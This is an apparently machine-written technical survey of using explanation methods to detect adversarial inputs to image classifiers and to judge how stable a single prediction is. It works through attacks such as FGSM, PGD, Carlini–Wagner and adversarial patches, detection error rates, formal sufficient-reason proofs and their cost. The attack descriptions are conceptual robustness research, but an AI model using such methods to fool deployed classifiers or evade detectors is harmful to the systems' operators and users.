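# Using explanations to detect adversarial inputs and judge how stable a single prediction is

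## Altered inputs, explanations and the three uses made of them

An adversarial example is an input to a machine-learning model, most often a photograph, that someone has changed slightly to make the model misclassify it. An explanation method scores each part of an input by how much it contributed to a single prediction. These scores are called attributions, and on a photograph they form a heat map called a saliency map. Researchers have tried for about a decade to use these maps to detect adversarial examples, and one picture of a dog and a cat shows why the idea is appealing and why it is difficult.

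In *Grad-CAM*, which introduced one of the most widely used explanation methods, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) gave a picture of a dog and a cat to VGG-16, a standard image classifier. VGG-16 assigned a probability of 0.4 to "boxer", a dog breed, and about 0.2 to "tiger cat". The saliency map for "boxer" highlighted the dog, and the one for "tiger cat" highlighted the cat. After they altered the pixels by an amount too small to see, VGG-16 assigned a probability above 0.9999 to "airliner" and about 10⁻²⁰ to "boxer".

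The maps for "boxer" and "tiger cat" still highlighted the right animals, which Selvaraju and colleagues took as a sign that their method withstands adversarial noise. The later version of the paper, Selvaraju (2016), adds the map for "airliner", which seems to highlight the background. Whether the saliency map changed therefore depends on the category it is drawn for. Someone who looked only at the map for the winning category would see the heat move from the dog to the scenery behind it and might well become suspicious, but someone who looked only at the map for the dog would notice nothing.

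### Scores, probabilities and the size of a change

A classifier computes a score $z_c$ for every category $c$ (the literature calls these scores logits) and picks the category with the highest. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The probabilities depend only on the gaps between scores, since adding ten to every score leaves them unchanged. In the dog picture, the gap between "airliner" and "boxer" must have been about 46 points, because $e^{-46}$ is roughly the probability left to "boxer". The airliner score may have risen far above the boxer score without the boxer score falling. Grad-CAM explains the score rather than the probability, which is probably part of why the boxer map survived.

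An adversarial perturbation is the change that turns an input into an adversarial one, and a definition needs a limit on its size. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) starts from an input that the model classifies correctly. Another input counts as adversarial if the model puts it in a different class, it lies within a distance ε of the original, and it is still a valid input (for an image, no pixel darker than black or brighter than white).

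*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes the three usual measures of distance between an original input and an altered one, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. L∞ is the largest change to any one number in the input, L2 is the Euclidean length of the change, and L0 is the number of pixels that differ.

The L∞, L2 and L0 measures of a change's size can disagree badly. A colour image of 299 by 299 pixels consists of 268,203 numbers. Shifting every number by 0.03, about eight of the 255 brightness steps, gives an L∞ size of 0.03, an L2 size of 15.5 and an L0 size of the whole image. Turning one black pixel white gives sizes of 1, 1.7 and 1. The single-pixel change is therefore far larger by L∞ but far smaller by L2 and L0. Carlini and Wagner don't claim that any of the three matches human perception, so "robust" means little without a stated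 measure and limit.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses a linear model, where the score is a weighted sum of the inputs, to explain why such a small change can affect a prediction. If each of $n$ inputs moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, and the weights have average magnitude $m$, the score rises by $\epsilon m n$. The total grows with the number of pixels even though the limit on each pixel stays fixed. With ε = 0.007, an average magnitude of 0.01 and the 268,203 numbers above, the score rises by almost 19 points. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out because it raises some terms of the sum and lowers others. A model can therefore withstand random noise and still be fooled by a perturbation no larger than the noise.

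The attacks that later tests name are all ways of searching for such a perturbation:

- FGSM, the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues, computes the slope of the model's error with respect to each input number and moves every number by ε in the direction that raises the error, all in one step.
- PGD, projected gradient descent, takes many smaller steps of that kind and after each one pulls the result back inside the limit, as Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, describe; BIM, the basic iterative method from *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016), is nearly the same procedure.
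- The Carlini–Wagner attack looks for the smallest change that works, by minimising the size of the perturbation plus a penalty that stops falling once a chosen wrong class leads by a set margin.
- AutoAttack, from Croce and Hein, runs four attacks with no settings to tune: two self-adjusting versions of PGD, a search for the nearest flip, and a search that uses only the model's outputs.

Most of these attacks need access to the model's internals to compute gradients, though adversarial examples made on one model often fool another. The standard versions are designed to fool only the model, but an informed attacker tries to fool the detector as well.

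### How explanation methods compute attributions

The simplest attribution is the input gradient. For each feature $x_i$, it gives the slope $\partial f/\partial x_i$, which is how fast the class score $f$ changes when $x_i$ changes slightly.

This is very nearly the calculation that FGSM performs. Liu, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, spell out the link. If $p_c$ is the probability of the correct class and the error is $-\log p_c$, then the gradient of the error is

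$$\nabla_x(-\log p_c) = -\frac{1}{p_c}\,\nabla_x p_c$$

The right-hand side is the gradient explanation of $p_c$ multiplied by a negative factor. One backward pass through the network computes the gradient, which a defender can display as a heat map and an attacker can use to choose the direction in which to change the input.

Gradients have a blind spot. Suppose a score rises with a feature until the feature reaches 1 and then stays flat, and the feature now stands at 2. The gradient there is zero, although the feature is the entire reason the score is high. Integrated gradients deals with this by starting from a baseline $x'$, such as a black image, and averaging the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

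$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second. The average gradient is one half and the feature moves by 2, so the attribution is 1, which equals the rise in the score. In general, the attributions sum to the difference between the score at the input and the score at the baseline. Software approximates the integral by averaging the gradient at evenly spaced points along the line. The attributions also depend on the choice of baseline. If the baseline is a black image, a black pixel gets an attribution of zero however the model uses it, because $x_i - x'_i$ is zero.

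Leave-one-out replaces one feature with a neutral value, runs the model again and records how far the score drops, so it needs no gradients. On images the feature is usually a patch, and the method is called occlusion. It handles redundant features poorly. Suppose a film review contains both "dreadful" and "awful", and either word alone is enough to raise the score for "negative" from 0 to 1. Removing either one leaves the score at 1, so both words get zero.

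SHAP, which borrows the Shapley value from game theory, gets round this by adding features one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging what each one contributes when it arrives. Write $v(S)$ for the score when only the features in the set $S$ are present, $N$ for the set of all features and $d$ for their number. The attribution of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl(v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\bigr)$$

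In the film review, whichever word comes first adds 1 and the other adds nothing. Each word comes first in one of the two orders, so each gets one half. Twenty features give more than a million sets $S$ to evaluate, so practical versions work from a sample or use the structure of the model.

Attribution methods also have to define what it means for a feature to be absent, since most models can't run on an incomplete input. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey by Sarpong and Commey (2026), describes two common approaches. One fills the gaps with values from reference data, which can turn a health record into one that no real patient could have. The other averages over inputs that have the same values for the remaining features, which is hard to estimate. The two approaches give different attributions unless the features are independent of each other.

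LIME explains a prediction by fitting a simple model, typically a weighted sum, to the original model's outputs on many random variations of the input. For images, it usually creates these variations by hiding patches. Variations closer to the original input count for more in the fit. The simple model's weights are the attributions. They describe the original model only in the neighbourhood that LIME sampled, and a second run with different random variations can give somewhat different attributions.

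Grad-CAM, the method behind the dog and the airliner, works on convolutional networks, whose layers hold stacks of grids called feature maps. Each feature map $A^k$ responds to some pattern and keeps track of where in the image the pattern occurs. Grad-CAM takes the gradient of the class score with respect to every cell of every map in a late layer and averages it over the $Z$ cells of each map to get one weight per map. Then it adds up the weighted maps and discards negative values:

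$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad M = \max\Bigl(0,\; \sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Bigr)$$

The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) notes that pixel-level gradient maps tend to be noisy. Grad-CAM produces cleaner but less detailed maps. For VGG-16, the map is a grid of 14 by 14 cells, stretched to cover the photograph. A perturbation spread thinly over all the pixels will never appear in such a map as a pattern of pixels and can appear only through its effect on the late layers.

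Sarpong and Commey conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions. This matters when building a defence, because a detector that computes integrated gradients from a black baseline is different from one that uses a blurred copy of the image as the baseline. The attributions themselves may also be fragile. In *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence*, Baniecki and Biecek (2023) catalogue attacks that change the attribution map but not the prediction, which is a failure of explanation stability rather than prediction stability.

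### What a detector's error rates mean

A detector gives each input a suspicion score and flags those that score above a threshold. The true positive rate is the share of adversarial inputs it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of normal inputs it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both. To avoid choosing a threshold, studies often report the AUC, the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate. It equals the chance that a random adversarial input gets a higher suspicion score than a random normal one. If two adversarial inputs score 0.9 and 0.4 and two normal ones score 0.5 and 0.1, the adversarial input scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUC is 0.75, compared with 0.5 for random guessing.

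The usefulness of an alarm depends heavily on how common attacks are, although none of these figures does. Suppose a website receives a million images, of which 100 are adversarial, and runs a detector with a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 5%. The detector catches 95 of the 100 but also raises 49,995 false alarms among the 999,900 normal images, so about one alarm in 527 is real. In a test set with equal numbers of normal and adversarial images, 95% of the same detector's alarms would be real.

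Its AUC would also be excellent, at 0.99 if the suspicion scores of the two groups follow bell curves of equal width. For even half the alarms on the website to be real, the false positive rate would have to drop to about one in 10,500 with no loss of true positives, and AUC gives almost no information about how a detector performs at such low rates. The harm from false alarms depends on what each alarm triggers. Running 50,000 images through a second model takes little compute, but having a radiologist reread 50,000 scans is not feasible.

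### Detecting, judging and repairing

Explanations can be used at three points. The first is just before anyone acts on a prediction, when a detector compares the input's attributions with those of normal inputs and holds back the prediction if they look odd. Liu and colleagues illustrate how this might work with a picture of a sandal that a classifier mistakes for a shirt. The picture's heat map doesn't resemble that of a real shirt.

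A user who doesn't suspect tampering may only want to know how much the input can change before this particular prediction changes. The flip distance measures this as the size of the smallest change that alters the predicted class. The question is whether attributions help to estimate or bound that distance.

Developers can repair the model by penalising attributions on parts of the input that shouldn't matter. They can also add a condition on attributions to adversarial training, in which the model learns from adversarial examples generated as it trains.

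A method that detects an attack does not necessarily measure the model's weakness or help to correct it. An untouched photograph can lie very close to the boundary between two categories, so its prediction is fragile even though a perfect detector rightly lets it through. Conversely, the Carlini–Wagner attack, with its margin set high, can push an image so far into the wrong category that the wrong prediction is stable under small further changes.

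Judging stability also requires the overall size of the gradients, which a saliency map usually doesn't show. Where the scores behave almost linearly, the L∞ flip distance is roughly the gap between the top score and the runner-up, divided by the sum of the absolute gradients of that gap. If every gradient doubles while the gap stays the same, the flip distance halves, but the heat map looks identical because software normally rescales it to fill the colour range. A detector that compares only the shapes of maps could therefore detect adversarial inputs well and still provide no information about the flip distance.

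Repairing a model is a separate task from detecting altered inputs or judging a prediction's stability. A detector doesn't make the model any harder to fool. Retraining might reduce the number of successful attacks but make the remaining ones harder to detect, if those are the ones with ordinary-looking attributions. Attribution maps can also improve without the model improving. Baniecki and Biecek describe ways of fine-tuning a model so that its explanations change while its predictions stay nearly the same, and a training term that rewards sensible-looking maps could do this unintentionally. Liu and colleagues warn that flaws in an explanation "indicate the presence but not the absence of vulnerability". A training experiment therefore has to report how often attacks still succeed on the repaired model, because tidier heat maps don't show that it is harder to fool.

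## Proofs of what an explanation can guarantee about one prediction

A linear model is simple enough to give exact answers about both attributions and flip distance. Take three features with weights (3, −1, 2) and a constant term, or bias, of −1.5. The model predicts the positive class if its score

$$f(x) = 3x_1 - x_2 + 2x_3 - 1.5$$

exceeds 0. At the input (1, 1, 0.5) the score is 3 − 1 + 1 − 1.5 = 1.5, so the prediction is positive. From a baseline of zeros, integrated gradients gives each feature its weight times its value, so the attributions are (3, −1, 1). Leave-one-out and SHAP give the same numbers if zero also stands for an absent feature.

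The most efficient attack under the L∞ measure moves every feature by the same amount ε, in whichever direction lowers the score. The score falls by 3ε + ε + 2ε = 6ε, so the attack reaches the boundary at ε = 1.5/6 = 0.25. The altered input is (0.75, 1.25, 0.25), which has a score of 0.

Changing the bias to −2.9 leaves the attributions at (3, −1, 1), because they don't depend on the bias. But the score drops to 0.1, and the change needed to flip the prediction becomes fifteen times smaller, about 0.017.

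Reporting the score next to the attributions would fix this example but not the general problem. Suppose the first model had a fourth feature that is 0 in this input and has a weight of 10. Its attribution is 0 and the score is still 1.5, but an attacker can now lower the score by 16ε, so the flip distance falls from 0.25 to 0.094. The flip distance depends on every weight, but when attributions multiply weights by feature values, a feature with a value of 0 gets an attribution of 0 whatever its weight is.

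### When an attack changes the map

The gradient of a linear model is its list of weights, whatever the input. If an attacker moves the input to (0.7, 1.3, 0.2), the score becomes −0.3 and the prediction flips, but the gradient is still (3, −1, 2). A gradient map can therefore reveal an attack only where the model isn't linear. The attributions do change, to (2.1, −1.3, 0.4), but each is the feature's value times a constant, so they give a detector no information that isn't already in the input.

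Most networks in this literature use ReLUs, units that output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Such a network is linear as long as the same units stay on, so its gradient map changes only if the perturbation switches some units on or off. In a large image classifier, the perturbation probably switches many units, but so do ordinary differences between photographs. A changed map is therefore not in itself a sign of tampering.

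For a network with a single layer there is an exact formula. Bhusal, Clifford and colleagues (2024), in *PASA*, derive it as background to a detector of adversarial examples. The network computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes it through a smooth function $H$, so $F(x) = H(\sum_j w_j x_j)$. Along the straight line from the baseline $x'$ to the input, the gradient for feature $i$ is always $w_i$ times the slope of $H$. Every feature shares the same average slope, and that average equals the rise in the output divided by the rise in the weighted sum. Hence

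$$\mathrm{IG}_i = \bigl[F(x) - F(x')\bigr]\,\frac{w_i\,(x_i - x'_i)}{\sum_j w_j\,(x_j - x'_j)}$$

The fraction is feature $i$'s share of the change in the weighted sum, and the bracket is the total of all the attributions. If the logistic function converts the first model's score to a probability, that probability rises from 0.18 at the baseline to 0.82 at the input, and the attributions are about (0.64, −0.21, 0.21). With the bias of −2.9, they are (0.47, −0.16, 0.16). The shares are the same in both cases. The total differs, but it measures the rise in probability from the baseline, not the input's distance from the boundary.

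Bhusal and colleagues also argue that when someone adds random noise to an input, the attributions change in proportion to the model's output. The formula does not prove this. They approximate the difference between two attribution maps by a single map drawn from the original input to the noisy one, and they treat $w$ as constant. A deep network has no single $w$, because its effective weights depend on which units are on, and the noise can switch units on or off.

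The proportionality can fail even in the linear model. Adding (0.1, 0.3, 0) to the input (1, 1, 0.5) leaves the score at 1.5, because the first change adds 0.3 and the second subtracts 0.3, yet the attributions move from (3, −1, 1) to (3.3, −1.3, 1). So the argument is a heuristic reason to try the detector, and only measurements can establish whether it works.

### Sufficient reasons and contrastive explanations

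A separate line of research looks for sets of features with a provable property instead of assigning scores. Marques-Silva (2022) surveys this work in *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* and objects that the popular attribution methods provide no guarantees, so an explanation for why a bank's model declined a loan can also fit an application that the model approves.

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again*, set out the two definitions that matter here. Write $v$ for the input and $\kappa(x)$ for the class that the model assigns to $x$. A set of features $S$ is enough for the prediction if

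$$\text{for every } x:\quad x_i = v_i \text{ for all } i \in S \;\Longrightarrow\; \kappa(x) = \kappa(v)$$

A sufficient reason is a set of this kind from which no feature can be dropped. It explains why the model made this prediction. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of features whose values can be changed to flip the prediction while all other features stay fixed. It explains why the model didn't make a different prediction.

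Suppose a model has three yes-or-no features and outputs 1 when "x₁ and (x₂ or x₃)" holds. For the input (1, 1, 1), holding features 1 and 2 at 1 guarantees the output, and so does holding features 1 and 3 at 1, so the sufficient reasons are {1, 2} and {1, 3}. Changing feature 1 alone, or features 2 and 3 together, flips the output, so the contrastive explanations are {1} and {2, 3}.

Every sufficient reason here shares at least one feature with every contrastive explanation, as it must. If a set of fixed features missed some contrastive explanation, all the features of that explanation would be free to change and the prediction could flip. The prediction can't flip if the fixed features include at least one from every contrastive explanation, because then no contrastive explanation has all its features free. The sufficient reasons are therefore exactly the minimal sets that "hit" every contrastive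 explanation, and the same holds with the roles swapped. Huang and Marques-Silva trace this hitting-set duality to a 1987 theory of how to diagnose faulty systems. It also means that a feature found in no sufficient reason is in no contrastive explanation, so an attacker never needs to change it.

SHAP values don't contain this information. With absent features set to 0, they are 2/3 for feature 1 and 1/6 for each of the others. The model "x₁ or (x₂ and x₃)" has the same SHAP values at (1, 1, 1), but the two lists of sets are swapped, so {1} and {2, 3} are now the sufficient reasons, and {1, 2} and {1, 3} are the contrastive explanations. An attacker can flip the first model's prediction by changing one feature but must change two to flip the second's.

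The size of the smallest contrastive explanation is the flip distance under the L0 measure, which counts altered features. This follows from a proof in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (Izza and Marques-Silva, 2023) that a set of $k$ features can flip a prediction exactly when an adversarial example exists at L0 distance $k$.

### Sufficient reasons within a stated distance

The definitions so far let a free feature take any value, though most attackers are more limited. They are also uninformative about the linear model, because a large enough change to any one feature flips its prediction. The only sufficient reason is therefore the set of all three features, with either bias.

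Huang and Marques-Silva consider only inputs within a distance ε of the original. A distance-restricted sufficient reason is a minimal set of features that, when held at their values, rules out every adversarial example within ε. They prove that the duality still holds under this restriction. The 2024 follow-up *Efficient Contrastive Explanations on Demand* lists both kinds of set to compute importance scores for features.

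In the linear model, with the L∞ measure and ε = 0.4, an attacker can lower the score by 1.2 through feature 1, by 0.4 through feature 2 and by 0.8 through feature 3. With the bias of −1.5, the score to overcome is 1.5. Fixing feature 1 leaves the attacker 1.2, which is too little, and so does fixing features 2 and 3. The sufficient reasons at other distances follow in the same way:

| Distance limit ε | Sufficient reasons, bias −1.5 | Sufficient reasons, bias −2.9 |
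|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | the empty set | the empty set |
| 0.2 | the empty set | {1, 2, 3} |
| 0.4 | {1} and {2, 3} | {1, 2, 3} |
| 1 | {1, 3} | {1, 2, 3} |

The two models have identical attributions, but their sufficient reasons differ at every limit from 0.2 upwards in the table. When the empty set is a sufficient reason, the prediction is stable within ε with nothing held fixed. The flip distance is the value of ε at which this stops being true, and a program that can check stability for any given ε can approximate that distance by binary search.

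If a minimal sufficient reason contains any features, an adversarial example exists within ε, because otherwise the empty set would have been sufficient. The guarantee therefore holds only against an attacker who can't change those features. An attacker can usually alter every pixel of a photograph, so the guarantee offers almost no protection there. It is more useful for a loan application, where some entries are much harder to falsify than others.

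A proof of stability also does not show that the prediction is right, since an attack can push an input well into the wrong class. Moving the linear model's input to (0.5, 1.5, 0) changes the score to −1.5, and a proof would then certify the wrong prediction out to 0.25, just as it did the right one.

### What the proofs cost

Huang and Marques-Silva's algorithm finds a sufficient reason by starting with every feature fixed and freeing them one at a time. After each step, a verifier either finds an adversarial example within ε or proves that none exists. If it finds one, the algorithm again fixes the feature it just freed. A model with 784 input pixels needs 784 checks.

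The result depends on the order in which the features are checked. In the linear model at ε = 0.4, with the bias of −1.5, going from feature 1 to feature 3 ends with {2, 3}, while going the other way ends with {1}. Checking the features separately and freeing all those that pass is also unsafe. At this distance each feature passes on its own, but freeing all three together lets the prediction flip. In *FAME*, Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026) point out that choosing the order is circular, because a good order requires knowing which features matter, which is what the explanation was supposed to reveal.

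Each check can take a lot of computation. A ReLU network is linear for any fixed pattern of on and off units, but 300 units allow up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns, or about 10⁹⁰. Verifiers avoid checking most of them by computing upper and lower bounds on the scores. If the bounds are inconclusive, the verifier splits the problem into two cases, with some unit on or off, and computes new bounds for each. This often works, but *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) notes that the problem is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast in every case.

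The first results, in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2018), were for tiny networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 units. On tables with 9 to 32 features, the best solver took less than a second on average, and the sufficient reasons contained about 60% of the features. Images of handwritten digits took about 53 seconds each, and the sufficient reasons contained 64% of the pixels on average. The search for the smallest sufficient reason, rather than just one from which no feature can be removed, never finished within an hour.

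They also freed the pixels in order from the top left corner to the bottom right, which left explanations made up mostly of the bottom of the image. They admit that these explanations, though logically correct, give a person little idea of why the network recognised the digit.

Huang and Marques-Silva reached networks with 300 ReLUs by using Marabou, an existing verifier, to run the checks. Their 45 networks, built for aircraft collision avoidance, have only five inputs, so each explanation took five checks, each limited to 80 minutes. If a check runs out of time, the algorithm keeps the feature fixed, so the final set still guarantees the prediction but may contain unnecessary features.

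These timeouts accumulate on large networks. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025) gives an example in which the usual procedure, applied to one handwritten digit on a network with about 230,000 ReLUs, finds a sufficient set that covers so much of the image that it explains almost nothing. The paper's remedy is to sort the features into those the verifier has proved can vary safely, those for which it has found a flip, and those it couldn't resolve.

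De Palma and colleagues illustrate the difference on a small breast-cancer classifier with nine features. The standard procedure returned features 6, 7 and 9, although it had found a flip only for feature 6 and had timed out on the other two. Their procedure leaves unresolved features free in later checks, which lets the search for flips vary more features. It found flips for features 6, 8 and 9 and left only feature 7 unresolved.

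On the large network, the pixels with a known flip cover a small part of the digit and suggest a recognisable change from one numeral to another. But that network had gone through certified training, which makes proofs about a network more likely to succeed, so the figure of 230,000 doesn't apply to an ordinary network of the same size.

*FAME* gains speed by accepting approximate answers. For every rival class, it computes a linear upper bound on how far that class's score could exceed the predicted class's. It then adds up the most that each feature in a batch could contribute to this bound, and if the total is at or below zero for every rival, it frees the batch at once. In the linear model at ε = 0.4, the bound is exact. It equals −1.5 + 1.2 = −0.3 for feature 1, so *FAME* can free that feature, but −1.5 + 1.2 + 0.4 = 0.1 for features 1 and 2 together, so it can't free both.

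The bounds for a deep network are looser. The prediction is still guaranteed, but the set may be larger than necessary, and if the bounds are loose enough the method can't free anything. Boumazouza and colleagues used this approach to produce the first such explanations for a ResNet, a common image classifier, on small CIFAR-10 photographs, where exact methods are infeasible. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) reports that, as of February 2026, verifiers could routinely certify moderately large image networks of this kind but still had serious difficulty with transformers, the architecture behind language models.

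Exact answers take little compute when the network is small. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) strengthens contrastive explanations, which guarantee only that some change to the listed features flips the prediction. The stronger version gives the new values and lists the features that must stay the same. For the rule "(x₁ and x₂) or x₃" at the input (1, 0, 0), one such explanation is that setting x₂ to 1 and keeping x₁ at 1 gives the output 1, whatever x₃ is.

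They computed these explanations for 3,755 predictions on 21 tabular datasets, using networks with hidden layers of 16 and 8 units. The computation took 0.31 seconds on average. An ordinary sufficient reason contained about 20 features on average, but flipping a prediction required changing only about two, and for at least half of the predictions changing one was enough. The features could take any value in their range, so small changes might not be enough. Still, guaranteeing a prediction can require fixing most of a record's features even when changing a single feature could overturn it.

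### Objections to local robustness as a guarantee

A model is locally robust at an input if no adversarial example exists within ε of it. Izza and Marques-Silva rely on verifiers for their own explanations, but they argue that proving local robustness is a misguided way to show that a model can be trusted. Any classifier that works on real-valued features and outputs more than one class must switch classes somewhere in its input space, and at that point it isn't robust for any ε, however small.

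Izza and Marques-Silva trained a one-feature classifier on five points: 0, 0.3 and 0.4 in one class, 0.7 and 1 in the other. It switches class at about 0.6946, so it isn't robust there. But a check of the five training points would find all of them robust for any ε below 0.0054, which could wrongly suggest that the whole classifier is robust to changes of that size. They criticize the annual competition for neural-network verifiers on these grounds, because it tests robustness at randomly chosen inputs.

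They also looked for such weak points in 13 image classifiers with 1,100 to 6,244 units each, whose simplified, binarised design makes exact reasoning easier. For every classifier, a solver found two inputs that received different classes but differed in only one feature, which could change by any amount. A second search let every feature change by at most one step on its discrete scale, and it also found such a pair for every classifier. The slowest search, a single-feature one, took 158 seconds.

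Izza and Marques-Silva are right that checking a sample of inputs doesn't certify a classifier everywhere. But even a perfect classifier would fail their test, because it also has to switch class somewhere. And the searches could range over every possible input, including images unlike anything a camera would produce. They reply that any estimate of which inputs are realistic may itself be wrong. That is a fair reason to be cautious about the estimate, but it doesn't make every boundary point a practical danger.

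The objection has much less force for a single prediction. The proof that the class stays the same within 0.0054 of the input 0.7 is valid whatever happens at 0.6946. The user of such a proof does have to accept its choice of ε and distance measure. For example, a proof that no pixel change of up to 0.03 flips a prediction doesn't cover rotating the photograph by five degrees, which can change many pixels by far more.

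## Measurements of how well one prediction holds

Exact proofs of stability are infeasible for most large networks, so researchers often alter the input many times instead and count how often the predicted class stays the same. Some scores from these tests measure the stability of the prediction and others measure the stability of the explanation, and the two are easy to confuse.

A tiny model shows how the two come apart. Its score is the larger of two features, $f(x) = \max(x_1, x_2)$, and it predicts the positive class if the score exceeds a threshold. The gradient is (1, 0) where $x_1$ is larger and (0, 1) where $x_2$ is larger, so the gradient map always puts all the weight on one feature. Different inputs and thresholds produce all four combinations (the sizes of the changes are L∞ sizes):

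| Prediction | Explanation | Input | Threshold | Change that flips the class | Change that switches the map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| stable | stable | (1, 0.2) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| stable | unstable | (1, 0.98) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| unstable | stable | (1, 0.2) | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.4 |
| unstable | unstable | (1, 0.98) | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Changing the input from (1, 0.98) to (0.98, 1) leaves the score at 1 but shifts the whole gradient map from the first feature to the second. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros also shifts completely, from (1, 0) to (0, 1). SHAP values change only slightly, from (0.51, 0.49) to (0.49, 0.51). Explanation stability therefore depends on the explanation method as well as the model.

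### How a map can change while the prediction stays the same

The attacks on explanations mentioned earlier do the same to real image classifiers. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2025) cites six papers from 2019 and 2020 in which changes to the image too small to see drastically altered the explanation map.

ReLU networks are piecewise linear, with a separate gradient for each region of inputs that share the same on and off units. The gradient can jump at the border between two regions even though the score is continuous there. An attacker can therefore search the regions near an input for one whose gradient gives a different explanation, rejecting any step that changes the predicted class. There may be many such regions if that class starts with a score well above the runner-up's.

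This problem is worse in deeper networks. Sarpong and Commey describe "gradient shattering", in which the gradients of a deep network vary so quickly from one input to the next that they resemble white noise. A common remedy, SmoothGrad, averages the gradients over noisy copies of the input. The resulting map is steadier, but it describes the neighbourhood of the input more than the input itself.

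Measuring a prediction's stability requires running the model on altered inputs and checking whether the predicted class changes. A change in the attribution map under a small perturbation doesn't show that the prediction is fragile, but attributions can help to choose which alterations to test.

### Masking the most important pixels

Jha, Jha and colleagues (2019), in *Attribution-driven Causal Analysis for Detection of Adversarial Examples*, suspected that an adversarial prediction depends on a small number of pixels with high attributions. If so, blackening those pixels should change an adversarial prediction but not a normal one. They computed integrated gradients from a black baseline, ranked the pixels with positive attributions and blackened the top few. Then they ran the model again and blackened more pixels until the predicted class changed.

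They tried this on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Besides the attacks introduced earlier they used DeepFool, which looks for the nearest class boundary by treating the model as roughly linear at each step. The table gives the share of images whose class changed:

| Images | Pixels hidden | Normal | FGSM | PGD | DeepFool | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
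| MNIST | top 20% | 19% | 72% | 68% | 67% | 53% |
| ImageNet | top 0.4% | 33% | 71–76% | 71% | 95% | 97% |

The difference is large, but a detector that flagged every change of class would wrongly flag a third of normal photographs. Hiding only the top 0.1% of pixels would lower that to 18%.

DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack minimise the change to an image, so they tend to leave it just past the decision boundary, where almost any disturbance might push it back. That may explain the 95% and 97% results on ImageNet better than a concentration of attributions does. Hiding the same number of random pixels would have helped to separate the two explanations, but Jha and colleagues report no such control. They also don't compare the test with the model's own confidence.

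The test worked best on adversarial patches, which are conspicuous stickers designed to make a model report a particular object wherever they appear. A baseball patch fooled the classifier on 747 of 1,000 photographs. When Jha and colleagues hid the top 0.4% of pixels, the class changed in 99.2% of those cases. It changed in 99.7% of cases for a banana patch and 98.1% for a toaster patch, each of which had fooled the classifier on about 350 photographs. Most of the hidden pixels lay inside the patch, so hiding them largely erased the attack.

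The test only blackens pixels that the map ranks highly. It uses no random sampling, but it can still miss a masking that changes the class. Jha and colleagues argue that checking the most heavily masked image is enough, because if any lighter masking changes the class, the heaviest masking will change it too. This assumes that the score keeps falling as pixels with positive attributions are masked. The score $1-(x_1-x_2)^2+0.1(x_1+x_2)$, with a threshold of 0.5, violates this assumption. At (1, 1) it equals 1.2, and both features have an attribution of 0.1. Masking either feature alone lowers the score to 0.1 and changes the class, but masking both gives a score of 1 and leaves the class unchanged.

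### Attribution-based confidence

The same eight researchers turned the idea into a score between 0 and 1. Jha, Raj and colleagues, in *Attribution-Based Confidence Metric For Deep Neural Networks*, presented it in 2019 at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. Their algorithm has four steps:

1. Compute the attribution $A_j$ of every feature $j$ for the predicted class.
2. Divide each attribution by the feature's value $x_j$, drop the sign and rescale the results so that they add up to one: $P_j = |A_j/x_j| \,/\, \sum_k |A_k/x_k|$.
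3. Make many copies of the input, resetting feature $j$ to its baseline value with probability $P_j$.
4. Report the share of copies that keep the predicted class.

The attributions make sampling more efficient. An image has far too many neighbours to sample evenly, and most random changes would affect pixels that hardly matter.

In the earlier linear model, dividing the attributions by the feature values gives the weights (3, −1, 2), so the probabilities are 1/2, 1/6 and 1/3. Suppose each copy resets one feature to zero. With the bias of −1.5, only resetting feature 1 flips the class, so the confidence is 1/2. With the bias of −2.9, resetting feature 3 also flips it, so the confidence drops to 1/6. But the model's own probability also drops, from 0.82 to 0.52, and needs no extra computation.

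The fourth feature from the earlier example has a value of 0 and a weight of 10, so its attribution divided by its value is 0/0. If the software treats this as 0, the confidence stays at 1/2. If it uses the weight of 10 instead, it picks the fourth feature in 10 of every 16 copies. Resetting that feature changes nothing because it is already zero, so the confidence rises to 13/16, even though adding the feature made the prediction easier to flip.

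In the third step, the probabilities add up to one, so a copy differs from the original in one feature on average, which would hardly ever matter in a photograph. But the paper's illustrations hide the top 0.2% and 4% of attributions, so the experiments probably changed many more features than the printed algorithm implies.

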